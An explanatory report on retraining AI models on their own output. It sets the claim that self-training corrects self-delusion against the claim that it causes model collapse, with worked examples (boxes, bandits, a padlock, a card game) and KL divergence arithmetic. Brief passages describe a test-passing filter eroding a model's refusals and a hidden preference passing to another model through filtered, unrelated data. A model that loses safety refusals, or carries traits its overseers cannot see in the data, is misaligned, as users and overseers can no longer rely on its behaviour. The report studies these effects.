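# Retraining AI models on their own behavior: when it corrects false beliefs and when it causes collapse

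## The training loop and the two claims about it

Self-training means training an AI model on text or actions that it or an earlier version of it produced. Developers often do this deliberately. For example, a model attempts thousands of programming exercises, and its successful attempts become training material for the next version. Self-training also happens unplanned when developers train new models on text from the web, some of which was written by models. Research has produced two claims about self-training that seem to conflict. One is that it removes a particular error that models pick up when they learn by imitation. The other is that models get worse when they train repeatedly on their own output, losing the rare content of the original data first.

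### How a predictor becomes an agent

A large language model is first trained to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model returns a probability for every possible next token. The negative natural logarithm of the probability of "chocolate" is then calculated, which is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. The loss is the average of these values over all tokens, and training lowers it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other methods in modern AI as ways to use what pretraining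 produces.

Pretraining doesn't require a model to act, but a model that can predict a chess grandmaster's next move can also play chess if a program plays whatever move the model predicts. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies agents of this kind. In the paper, a marker at the start of the record indicates that the game ended in success, and the model then predicts which moves would appear in such a record.

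Text works the same way. A program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and asks for the next one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x as a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. We can treat the token as an event the model predicts or as an action the model takes. The symbol π stands for the policy, which is the rule (usually a set of probabilities) that a model or agent uses to pick its next action.

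Suppose a developer asks a model to repair a program. The model writes a patch, a computer runs the program's tests and returns an error message, and the model writes a second patch that passes. The record of this exchange is a rollout, which is one run of a model acting or answering, including any feedback from outside the model. If the developer adds the rollout to the model's training set, the model then learns from its own behavior, which closes the loop.

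### The four parts of the loop

What a model can learn from rollouts depends on which model generates them, what the environment adds, which rollouts the filter keeps, and what other data the developer mixes in.

The generator, the model that produces the training text, may be the current model, an earlier saved copy of it, or a series of its predecessors. When the text comes from the web, nobody has chosen the generator.

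Environment feedback is the information in the record that the model did not write, such as a test result, a game outcome or a user's reply. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data a model collects by calling tools, running code or working in a simulator from purely synthetic data, which it writes without outside contact. A rollout whose outcomes came from the environment is a grounded rollout. If the model in the repair example had written "all tests pass" itself and no computer had run the tests, the record would look almost identical but would not be grounded.

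A filter, or verifier, is any procedure for choosing which self-generated examples stay in the training set. It can compare an answer with a known solution, run unit tests or call a proof checker. If there is no known solution, it can take a majority vote among the model's attempts. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts STaR, which keeps a chain of reasoning if it ends in the right answer, with Constitutional AI, which selects examples that agree with written safety principles.

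A test suite can provide both feedback and a filter. The error messages recorded during a run are feedback from the environment, and a rule that keeps only the runs that end in a pass is a filter. A developer can use either without the other. For example, keeping every run with its true result attached provides feedback without filtering. Discarding the failed runs leaves the model fewer records of its own mistakes to train on.

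The last part is data mixing, the combination of self-generated examples with human, expert or earlier data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, express it as three shares that add up to one:

next training data = α × (output of the new model) + β × (data the previous generation used) + γ × (original data)

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) represents the mix of synthetic and human data with one weight, λ, the synthetic share. At λ = 0.9, nine in ten examples come from the model and one from people.

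### What the training step does with a rollout

Supervised fine-tuning continues the prediction training described above on a chosen set of examples, raising the probability of the tokens in the rollouts that passed the filter. Reinforcement learning gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. According to Yang and colleagues, a reward that only selects examples leads to supervised fine-tuning, while a numerical reward that enters the update leads to reinforcement learning.

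Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. Fine-tuning on the successes uses those two attempts and ignores the other six. A simple form of reinforcement learning uses all eight. It scores each success 1 and each failure 0, then subtracts the group average of 0.25 from each score. Each success gets a weight of +0.75, which makes the model more likely to repeat that attempt, and each failure gets a weight of −0.25, which makes the model less likely to repeat it.

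Zhao and colleagues call learning on-policy when the examples come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including stored rollouts from an earlier version. The distinction matters because a model trained only on other people's text gets no practice continuing from its own mistakes, which it has to do constantly in use.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each use either stored or fresh data. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of supervised fine-tuning. Both sample eight answers per question and keep only correct ones within 3,500 tokens. One version keeps drawing new answers from the current model, while the other draws a batch and trains on it for the equivalent of 50 steps before drawing again. The results suggest that the benefit comes mainly from fresh data, more than from any refinement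 of the reward. However, *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on reused rollouts could equal or beat a standard on-policy method in competition mathematics and coding. How much fresh data helps probably depends on the method and the task.

### The claim of correction and the claim of collapse

Douglas and colleagues hold that imitation leaves a model with systematic errors about its own actions. A model that learned from experts who knew more than the data recorded may take its own choices as evidence of what the experts knew (self-delusion). A model that learned mostly from weak players may choose its first move as if it would play the rest of the game as weakly as they did (predictor-policy incoherence). In their view, a bigger model or more of the same data does not help, because the model already predicts its data correctly and the errors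 arise when someone uses those predictions to act. They argue that retraining the model on its own actions and the real results does help. The trainer does not need to see the hidden facts behind the results, as long as those facts do not depend on the model's choice and the environment then returns what truly happened.

Shumailov and colleagues argue that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation of models produces data that pollutes the next generation's training set. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution (its low-probability content). In late collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. They consider collapse inevitable when each generation learns only from the previous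 one's output, as their theorems assume, and conclude that developers need continued access to data from people.

Other researchers define "model collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 publications. Three concern average error on real data: any increase, a catastrophic increase, or an increase without limit. Four concern the output: shrinking variance, the loss of rare content, whole categories disappearing or blurring together, and invented content that the original data would never contain. The eighth is a change in how much a model gains from additional data. Whether a result counts as collapse can therefore depend on the definition. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on its own pictures, its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and they called that collapse. Gerstgrasser and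 colleagues, who defined collapse as error that keeps growing, took the levelling-off as evidence that it had not occurred.

In this report, model collapse means the degradation of models trained over generations on model output, usually starting with the loss of rare content. Xie and Hu distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what a model learned from an old one. Collapse can result from repeated training on model output alone, without a new task.

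The two claims concern different quantities. The correction claim is about a conditional probability, the chance of a result given the model's action. A model gets this right if its predicted chance of success equals the rate at which it succeeds. The collapse claim is about how often the model produces each kind of text, and whether that matches how often the kind occurred in the original data. The training loops also differ. Douglas and colleagues have an environment that reports true results, and in their proof about weak play a filter keeps only the runs that earned the reward. In the theorems of Shumailov and colleagues, there is no environment or filter, and retraining uses none of the original data.

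One proof by Douglas and colleagues shows how far apart the quantities lie. In a game with a single move, k rounds of retraining on rewarded runs leave each action with a probability proportional to

(its starting probability) × (its chance of reward)^k

If two actions start out equally likely, and one has a 0.9 chance of reward and the other 0.6, the weaker action has a 40 percent share after one round and less than 2 percent after ten. This is the improvement expected under the correction claim for an agent that is meant to win, but it is a loss of rare content for a model that is meant to reproduce the range of the original data. Equally good actions keep their original proportions in the proof, but the proof uses exact probabilities, and a real training run has only a finite sample of rollouts.

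### Measuring the gap with KL divergence

Both lines of work need a number for how far one probability distribution is from another, and the usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines it, for distributions P and Q over the same set of outcomes, as

D(P‖Q) = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Suppose a model's programs pass their tests half the time, but the model predicts a pass with probability 0.9. With the true rates as P and the predictions as Q, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. If retraining lowers the prediction to 0.5, the divergence falls to zero. Douglas and colleagues measure self-delusion by this divergence between the true and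 predicted chances of success.

The order of P and Q matters. Swapping them in the example gives 0.37 instead of 0.51, and the difference can be much larger when some content is rare. If one percent of human text is of a kind that a model never produces, the divergence is infinite with human text as P, because the formula divides by zero, but only about 0.01 with the model's output as P.

Developers commonly use that opposite direction in reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training on human preferences as maximising the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty lets the model shift toward high-reward answers but keeps it close to the reference, and the model cannot learn to produce an answer to which the reference gives zero probability. By the arithmetic above, though,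 dropping rare content adds very little to the penalty, so a small penalty is weak evidence that the rare content survived.

### Four results to keep apart

Self-training can change how well a model predicts outcomes, how varied its outputs are, how well it performs tasks and how it behaves. An improvement in one of these does not guarantee an improvement in the others.

Retraining a model on true results can improve its predictions of outcomes without improving its skill. For example, a model that guesses hidden coin tosses might predict that every guess will be right. Retraining can lower that prediction to the correct 50 percent, but the model will still guess right only half the time. Pretraining loss also measures prediction. Raschka cautions that it does not measure success at tasks, though he finds it tracks perceived performance surprisingly well.

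Diversity can fall while average accuracy rises. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error on rare data alone. Suppose rare text makes up one percent of the total and a model's loss is 3.00 on both rare and common text. If retraining doubles the loss on rare text to 6.00 but lowers it to 2.95 on the rest, the average loss still improves, from 3.00 to 2.98.

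Conduct includes honesty, flattery and the refusal of dangerous requests. Developers often train it in the same stage as skill. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and being helpful, honest and harmless among the things that reinforcement learning teaches. But a filter that runs unit tests selects for passing tests and doesn't check whether the model still refuses requests for malware. Zhao and colleagues call it support attrition when, after training, a model no longer shows a behaviour that it used to show with appreciable probability. A model can lose a refusal in this way while its mathematics scores go up.

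A model's behavior can also change when its training data contains nothing about that behavior. Xie and Hu describe experiments on subliminal learning in which a model with an induced preference for owls generated data unrelated to owls. A second model built from the same base model also came to prefer owls after training on that data, even when the experimenters had filtered it. The preference did not carry over when the two models started from different base models.

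## How a model comes to take its own choices for evidence

An expert who knows which of two boxes holds a prize opens that box every time, so every opened box in the expert's records contains a prize. A model trained on these records learns to predict a prize whenever a box is opened, even if the model picked the box at random. In the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations* (2021), Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues use this puzzle to explain self-delusion, the error of treating a self-generated action as evidence about a hidden fact. Ortega and Braun had described the problem in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009), before language models made it a practical concern.

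### Two boxes, a prize and a frog

One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. The expert learns the arrangement, opens the prize box, and records which box it opened and what was inside. Only two records can occur, "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", and each makes up half of the data. The model never sees the arrangement, which we call θ.

Suppose the expert opens box 1 and the model has to predict the contents. The correct prediction averages over the two arrangements and weights each by its probability given the expert's choice, a:

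P(prize | a) = sum over θ of P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1

The expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there, so the choice reveals where the prize is. The prediction is always right as long as the expert chooses the box.

When the model chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2, because the expert opened each box half the time. A program draws box 1 from these probabilities and adds it to the record. The model then predicts the contents as before and gives the prize a probability of 1. It would have done the same for box 2. But the random draw did not depend on where the prize was, so half the time the box contains a frog.

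The location of the prize is a confounder, a hidden factor that influences both an action and its outcome. It determines which box the expert opens and what the expert finds there, so opening a box seems linked to finding a prize. When a program picks the box at random, the location no longer affects the choice, and that link disappears.

Researchers mark this difference with the do-operator. As Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, define it, do(x) sets a variable to the value x and replaces whatever would normally determine it. In the puzzle, the expert's knowledge normally determines the choice. Without that knowledge the choice carries no information about the arrangement, so each arrangement keeps its starting probability of 1/2:

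P(prize | do(a)) = sum over θ of P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The delusion is the gap between the model's probability of 1 and the actual probability of 1/2. The KL divergence between the two distributions is infinite because the model gives zero probability to a frog, which turns up half the time.

More records of the same kind would not help, since they would all end in a prize. We also couldn't detect the problem from the records alone. If the host instead waited for the player to choose and then put the prize in the chosen box, the records would look the same, but a random choice would win every time, and P(prize | do(a)) would be 1. Ortega and colleagues conclude that we need to know the causal structure to work out the effect of an action. Here, that means knowing whether the prize was in place before the choice.

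A request for success can cause the same error. The chess-playing agents in the previous section start from a marker indicating a win. Ortega and colleagues class such a marker as an action, because someone chose it rather than observed it. Suppose that on some days both boxes hold frogs. If we put "prize" at the start of the record, the model predicts as if one of today's boxes held a prize.

### The five-armed bandit

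The boxes allow only one choice, so to see what happens over many rounds, Ortega and colleagues use a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem modeled on a slot machine with several arms. One of five arms, chosen at random, pays out with probability 0.75, and the others with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but picks it with probability only 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1. An imitator isn't told which arm is best but could work it out from the payouts.

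Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. To update its probabilities, it multiplies each possibility's starting probability by the chance of what happened if that possibility were true. The two ways of updating differ only in whether they include the chance that an expert would have picked arm 3.

| Best arm | Starting probability | Chance that the expert picks arm 3 | Chance that arm 3 pays nothing | Product with the choice | Product without the choice |
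|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.05 |
| Each other arm | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.015 | 0.15 |

Dividing by the total over all five arms gives the new probability that arm 3 is best:

With the choice as evidence: 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 1/3

Without it: 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 1/13

The same failed pull raises the probability from 1/5 to 1/3 in one case and lowers it to 1/13 in the other. The chance that the imitator pulls arm 3 again rises from 20 percent to about 27 percent in the first case and falls to about 14 percent in the second.

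The error grows with repetition. When an imitator counts its own choices as evidence, each choice of arm 3 multiplies that arm's odds against any one rival by six (0.6/0.1), while a failure only divides them by three (0.75/0.25), so every failed pull doubles the odds. After five failures in a row on arm 3, this imitator is 89 percent sure that arm 3 is best, while one that doesn't count its own choices puts the chance at about 0.1 percent.

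Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each rule. Arm 1 was the best throughout, and each digit below is one pull.

| Own choices count as evidence | Own choices count as interventions |
|---|---|
| 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

In the left column, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm. In the right column, every run tried several arms and then picked arm 1 eight or nine times in the last ten rounds. Six runs can only illustrate the effect. The long stretches of a single arm on the left are surprising under the stated rule, because an imitator that is certain of the best arm should still pick it only 60 percent of the time.

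Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) took better measurements in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*. They trained a neural network with a memory to predict the expert's choices in the same bandit, over games of 100 rounds and with ten random seeds. They generated new expert data for every training update, so the network could not fail by memorizing a small dataset. Its choices closely matched those of an imitator that counts its own actions as evidence, and it did much worse than the expert. The network acquired this faulty update by learning to predict the expert well, without anyone programming it in.

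Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar bandit for 2,000 rounds in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*. At some settings, imitators that counted their own choices as evidence kept pulling their first arm for the whole game. They had picked that arm at random from five, so they succeeded about one time in five. Small changes in the expert's error rate or in the noise of the feedback could switch such an imitator from matching the expert to failing completely. Imitators that left out their own choices matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information.

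Engineers had seen driving systems similarly keep repeating their last steering or braking action. Vuorio and colleagues describe how a confounder could cause this. Human drivers who have heard a forecast of ice slow down even when they can't see any. A car that learned from their driving but was not given the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is free of ice, and keep going fast.

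### Counterfactual teaching and DAgger

Developers usually can't apply the corrected formula directly, because it requires a probability for every hidden fact, and they may not know what the hidden facts are. Ortega and colleagues propose changing the training data instead. In their method, a training game goes as follows:

1. A program draws the hidden fact and shows it to the expert but not to the model.
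2. The model predicts the expert's next action and then draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The expert states what it would have done. Training raises the probability that the model gave to this answer, and the program then discards the answer.
4. The environment responds to the model's action, and training also improves the model's prediction of that response.
5. The game continues from the action that the model took.

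They call the third step counterfactual teaching, because the expert's answer describes an action that nobody took. The fourth step is factual teaching.

The bandit shows why this works. In some training games, the model pulled arm 3 first and won nothing. The model chose blindly, so arm 3 is best in one of every thirteen such games, and the expert names it as the next pick about 14 percent of the time. In recordings of the expert's own games that began the same way, arm 3 is best in one of every three, and the expert picks it next about 27 percent of the time. Because the visible history is the same in both cases, a model that learns to predict the expert accurately will give arm 3 a probability of about 14 percent if it trains on its own games and about 27 percent if it trains on the expert's.

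The method resembles DAgger (dataset aggregation), which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced for a different problem. DAgger first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. Then, over many rounds, it runs the current policy, gets the right action from the expert for each situation the policy reached, adds these examples to the dataset and trains again on everything collected so far.

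Ross and colleagues wanted to stop small mistakes from compounding, a problem that doesn't involve a hidden fact. An imitator that makes one mistake may land in a situation the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes more mistakes. If its error rate in the expert's own situations is ε, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1 percent and 100 steps, an imitator that stayed on the expert's path would make about one mistake, but the upper bound is 100, or one at every step.

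According to Ortega and colleagues, this is the main difference between the two problems. An imitator that predicts the expert's actions perfectly makes no initial mistake, so it gains little from DAgger's extra data. It still has the self-delusion problem, because perfect predictors of the expert's records are the kind of model that has it.

The same training data can solve both problems. Swamy and colleagues showed that counterfactual teaching is equivalent to an earlier algorithm by Ross and Bagnell, which trains a separate policy for each time step on the situations that the earlier policies reach. Vuorio and colleagues tested DAgger itself on three simulated control tasks, each with a fact hidden from the imitator: a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls might be swapped, a running robot with an unknown target speed, and an ant-like robot with an unknown destination. Plain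 imitation did poorly in all three, while DAgger quickly approached the performance of an imitator that knew the hidden facts.

Both methods need an expert who can answer questions about the model's situations throughout training, which is expensive if the expert is a person. Vuorio and colleagues also tried a method that uses recorded demonstrations and lets the model explore the environment. One network learns to infer the hidden fact only from how the environment responds, and a second network learns what the expert does given that fact. This method matched DAgger on two of the three tasks and came close on the third, which suggests that real responses from the environment can replace much of the expert's input. The next section describes how Douglas and colleagues go further and retrain a model on its own actions and the true results of those actions, without an expert.

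### What recorded demonstrations leave out

Recorded demonstrations alone are usually not enough for counterfactual teaching. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 1 and finding a prize, but the model in training picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2, so the game cannot continue. Substituting a recording in which the expert opened box 2 would give the wrong result, because the expert opened that box only when it held the prize, and the model should have found a frog. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this flaw, because the expert's choices depended on where the prize was hidden.

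Vuorio and colleagues proved that demonstrations can be enough under strong conditions. The hidden fact must stay the same throughout each recording, there must be infinitely many recordings of infinite length, and in each one the expert must try every action in every situation infinitely often. The bandit expert could meet the last condition, since it pulls each wrong arm a tenth of the time and a long enough recording would show each arm's reward. The expert with the boxes never opens the wrong one, so no number of recordings would be enough.

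Another approach is to supply the causal structure. Zhang and colleagues consider a highway-driving policy that learns from drone footage. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. In their worked example, the driver always earns the full reward of 1, while a perfect copy of the driver's recorded behavior earns 0.5 on average. They give an exact test for when imitation is possible without further knowledge of the probabilities. The test is whether knowing some set of the variables the imitator can see removes every link between the action and the reward except the action's own effect. The highway example fails because the tail light affects both the driver's action and the reward. If it affected only the action, the imitator could copy the driver's behavior from positions and speeds and do equally well.

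*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) instead distinguishes facts that only the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. An airline's pricing staff, for example, know about seasonal events that are missing from the data, while changes in operating costs alter the final prices without their knowledge. The method learns from fixed recordings if the unseen noise is added to the expert's action and the noise at one time is unrelated to the noise much earlier. The imitator can then use the distant past to separate the expert's intended action from the noise.

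*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) tests imitators in mazes where a simulated robot has a compass that wind can disturb. The compass reading goes along with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but the relationship changes when the wind does. Imitators that used every reading had almost no success. The paper then uses a diagram of what influences what to decide which readings an imitator should ignore. With this help, an imitator that learned only from demonstrations reached 89 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze, but 71 percent in a large one and 31 percent with a humanoid robot, because small mistakes compounded over hundreds of steps. Two methods that also let the imitator gather its own experience reached about 90 percent on average. Ignoring the misleading readings therefore did not stop mistakes from compounding, which is the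 problem DAgger was designed to address, but experience in the environment helped.

### When the error is small

Self-delusion requires a hidden fact that affects the expert's choices. If the model can see the fact, conditioning on its own action gives the same answer as treating that action as an intervention. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) shows that the two calculations also agree if every action follows deterministically from a single policy. Seeing the action then adds no information for anyone who knows the policy and the history, because they could have predicted it.

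In less extreme cases, the size of the error depends on how informative the choices are compared with the feedback. If the best arm in the bandit paid out 95 percent of the time and the others 5 percent, a failure would divide the odds that the chosen arm was best by 19, which outweighs the factor of six from the choice. After one failed pull, an imitator that counted its own choice as evidence would lower the probability that arm 3 was best from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The correct figure would be about 1 percent, but the imitator would still move on to other arms.

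When Vuorio and colleagues varied both quantities, they again found that plain imitation kept up with the expert only when the expert's choices were noisier than the environment. A more consistent expert can therefore be a worse teacher in this respect, because each of its choices is stronger evidence about the hidden fact. With the running robot, plain imitation did as well as DAgger when a reliable signal showed whether the robot was above or below its target speed. The researchers had to randomize the signal 20 percent of the time to make plain imitation clearly fail.

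### A model's own words

In a conversation, a model predicts what comes next from both the user's words and its own. Here the hidden fact may be what a writer knew, intended or felt. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying there are tacos. The chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it answers "cheeseburgers". People who state what is on a menu have usually read it, so in human text such a statement is good evidence about the menu. The same statement is not evidence when a program samples it from a model's probabilities. Real language models make false statements for several reasons, which a later section covers.

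A plain sequence predictor treats all words alike, whoever wrote them. Ortega and colleagues suggest thinking of a word from outside and the same word from the model as two different symbols, which the model must learn to use differently. This gives the model much more to learn, since three two-valued symbols can form 8 histories, but 64 if the author of each also matters.

There is now evidence that chatbots pick up some of this difference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of the language model OLMo-3 32B's predictions on its own text and on other models' text at each stage of training. Entropy is low when a model concentrates its predictions on a few options. After pretraining alone, entropy did not differ between the two kinds of text. After supervised fine-tuning, it was lower on the model's own text, but only where the formatting marked that text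 as the assistant's turn. Later training extended the effect to other formats. A model needs some such signal to discount its own statements as evidence. But the experiment measured confidence, and a model could become more confident after its own words without discounting them.

Ortega and colleagues also argue that if a language model generates a lot of text and someone adds it to the training corpus, retraining on that corpus will only confirm the model's delusions. They did not test this, but the boxes can illustrate it. Suppose the model writes both entries of each record. It draws a box at random and then writes "prize", because it gives the prize a probability of 1. Its records are then indistinguishable from the expert's, and retraining on them changes nothing, however many times a developer repeats it. Adding the expert's original records, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend doing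 with original data to prevent model collapse, changes nothing either, because those records also contain only prizes. If someone instead opens the boxes and writes down what is inside, half of the model's records will end in a frog, and retraining on them will lower the probability it gives the prize to 1/2. Mixing in an equal number of the expert's records would raise that probability to 3/4, unless the model had some way to tell whose records they were.

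## The padlock and card games

Opening the boxes and recording their real contents is a small case of a more general repair, which Douglas and colleagues presented in 2024 as a poster at a workshop on language-model agents at the machine learning conference ICLR. Their paper is the main source for the claim that retraining a model on its own behavior can correct false beliefs. It has a short proof about self-delusion and a longer one about predictor-policy incoherence, each with a small experiment. The experiments use toy games and small networks, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to later work.

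### Why a model's own actions give the right odds

Suppose an expert sees a hidden fact o and takes an action a with probability π(a | o). The environment then returns a result s with probability τ(s | a, o). Each hidden fact occurs with probability P(o). The records contain only a and s, so a model trained on them learns

Q(s | a) = sum over o of τ(s | a, o) × P(o) × π(a | o) / P(a)

P(a) is the share of all records in which the expert took action a. The delusion comes from the fraction at the end, which is above 1 for hidden facts that make the expert favor the action and below 1 for those that make the expert avoid it. When the expert opens box 1 in the prize puzzle, the fraction is 2 if the prize is there and 0 if it is in box 2, so the predicted chance is again 1.

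A model that can't see o takes each action at the same rate whatever o is. In its records π(a | o) equals P(a), so the fraction is always 1 and drops out. If the environment supplies the results, training on these records teaches

Q(s | a) = sum over o of τ(s | a, o) × P(o)

For the boxes this is 1/2, the same answer the do-operator gives. The developer reaches this answer without knowing what the hidden fact is or how likely its values are. (The appendix describes the new data as "exhibiting" confounding because a and o are independent. This must be a slip, since independence removes the confounding.) For longer games, Douglas and colleagues also make each term depend on the visible history, but their formal treatment covers only a hidden fact behind a single step.

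The argument depends on three conditions. The results must be real, because τ describes the environment and not the model's guesses about it. The failures must stay in the data, because the formula gives the probability of every result. And the hidden fact must vary from run to run independently of the action. Douglas and colleagues state this last condition, saying that someone has to guarantee a freshly randomized hidden fact, then let the model act and observe what follows. If the host never moved the prize out of box 1, the retrained model would learn that box 1 always wins, which would be true of this pair of boxes but wouldn't help it choose from another pair.

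### Fifteen switches

The experiment on self-delusion uses a padlock with 15 two-way switches, which opens when the switches match a secret code. The switches start in random positions, and the player flips one per turn. The code's first ten bits are the same in every game, while the last five change. The experts who generated the training games knew the whole code and needed at most 15 flips. Their records show the starting positions, the flips and a marker for success, but not the code itself. A model can work out the ten fixed bits from these records, but not the other five for a new game.

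A smaller version with three fixed and three changing switches shows how the delusion arises. Suppose the changing switches start at 000 and the model flips them one after another. The lock passes through 000, 100, 110 and 111, four of the eight possible settings, so it should be open by the end in half of all games. But an expert flips all three switches only when all three are wrong, so the lock then always opens. A model trained on expert games therefore predicts success with probability close to 1.

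Douglas and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, for 2,000 steps on expert games. They then let it play, marked the runs that never found the code as failures, and trained it for another 2,000 steps on its own games. They also trained a comparison model for 4,000 steps on random flips, with no expert games. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the true chance that the lock opens and the model's prediction.

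| Training | Delusion measure | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Random flips only | not reported | 0.049% |

The delusion measure fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773, about an eighth of its starting value. A model would have a divergence of 1.3863 if it gave a probability of 25 percent to something certain, and 0.1773 if it gave 84 percent.

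But the model hardly played better. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of wins if each model played 10,240 games, with 1,667 wins before retraining and 1,746 after. If that was the number of games, the difference could well be chance. The small gain isn't surprising, because knowing the true odds doesn't reveal the five unknown bits. These have 32 possible settings, so a player who tries about five of them will win 16 percent of the time and has to try more to do better. Douglas and colleagues argue that the retrained model can learn to do this when asked for a success, since it has now seen which of its own runs worked, but the scores show at most a slight effect.

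The last row shows why the paper recommends starting with demonstrations even though they cause the delusion. The comparison model's success rate of 0.049 percent matches trying 16 of the 32,768 possible settings, so it did no better than blind guessing. The other model had learned the ten fixed bits from expert games, which takes a lot of data, and correcting its predictions afterwards took little further training.

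In the smaller version, the training loss settled at a higher value on the model's own games than on the experts' games. We should expect this, because the outcome of a guess is harder to predict than the outcome of an expert's move, so the higher loss here doesn't indicate that the model got worse.

### Changing which records go into training

The boxes are simple enough that we can calculate what happens when a developer breaks one of the conditions. Douglas and colleagues did not do this calculation, but it follows from their formula.

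As shown in the previous section, the prediction stays at 1 if the model writes the contents of the box itself. The same happens if the contents are real but a filter keeps only the runs that end in a prize. Half of the model's runs end in a frog, and the filter removes them. Every record left in the training set is true, but the model still learns that the probability of a prize is 1.

The delusion is weaker when the developer filters out fewer failures. If the developer keeps all the successes and a share f of the failures, the predicted chance of a prize is 1 / (1 + f). For example, keeping one failure in ten gives a predicted chance of about 0.91.

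The previous section's equal mixture of expert records and the model's own runs gave 3/4. More generally, if the developer keeps all of the model's runs and unlabeled expert records make up a share w of the mixture, the predicted chance is

w × 1 + (1 − w) × 1/2 = w + (1 − w)/2

| Records used for retraining | Predicted chance of a prize | Delusion (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Own choices, real contents, all runs | 0.50 | 0 |
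| The same, plus 10% expert records | 0.55 | 0.005 |
| The same, plus 50% expert records | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| The same, plus 90% expert records | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Own choices, real contents, successes only | 1 | infinite |
| Own choices, contents written by the model | 1 | infinite |

More rounds do not change any of these rows as long as the mixture stays the same, because the expert records reintroduce their share of the delusion each time.

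This conflicts with the usual advice for preventing collapse, which is to keep original data in the mix. In this example, a small share of expert data does little harm, but a mix that is mostly expert data, without labels, brings back most of the overconfidence.

### The three-card game

Predictor-policy incoherence can arise even if the model sees everything. The uncertainty is then about who will make the later moves.

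Douglas and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Starting with a diamond and playing a heart on any later turn always loses.

Suppose the training data comes from players who choose every card at random. After a first diamond, these players win a quarter of their games, because they need two more diamonds. After a first heart they win half. A model that predicts them perfectly, and that we ask for a winning game, will then choose a diamond first with probability

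(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

This is correct for the random players, since two thirds of their wins start with a heart, but it is a poor way to choose a card. After a first diamond, the model would always play two more diamonds, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way, so it would always win. But it picks its first card as if a random player were going to take over.

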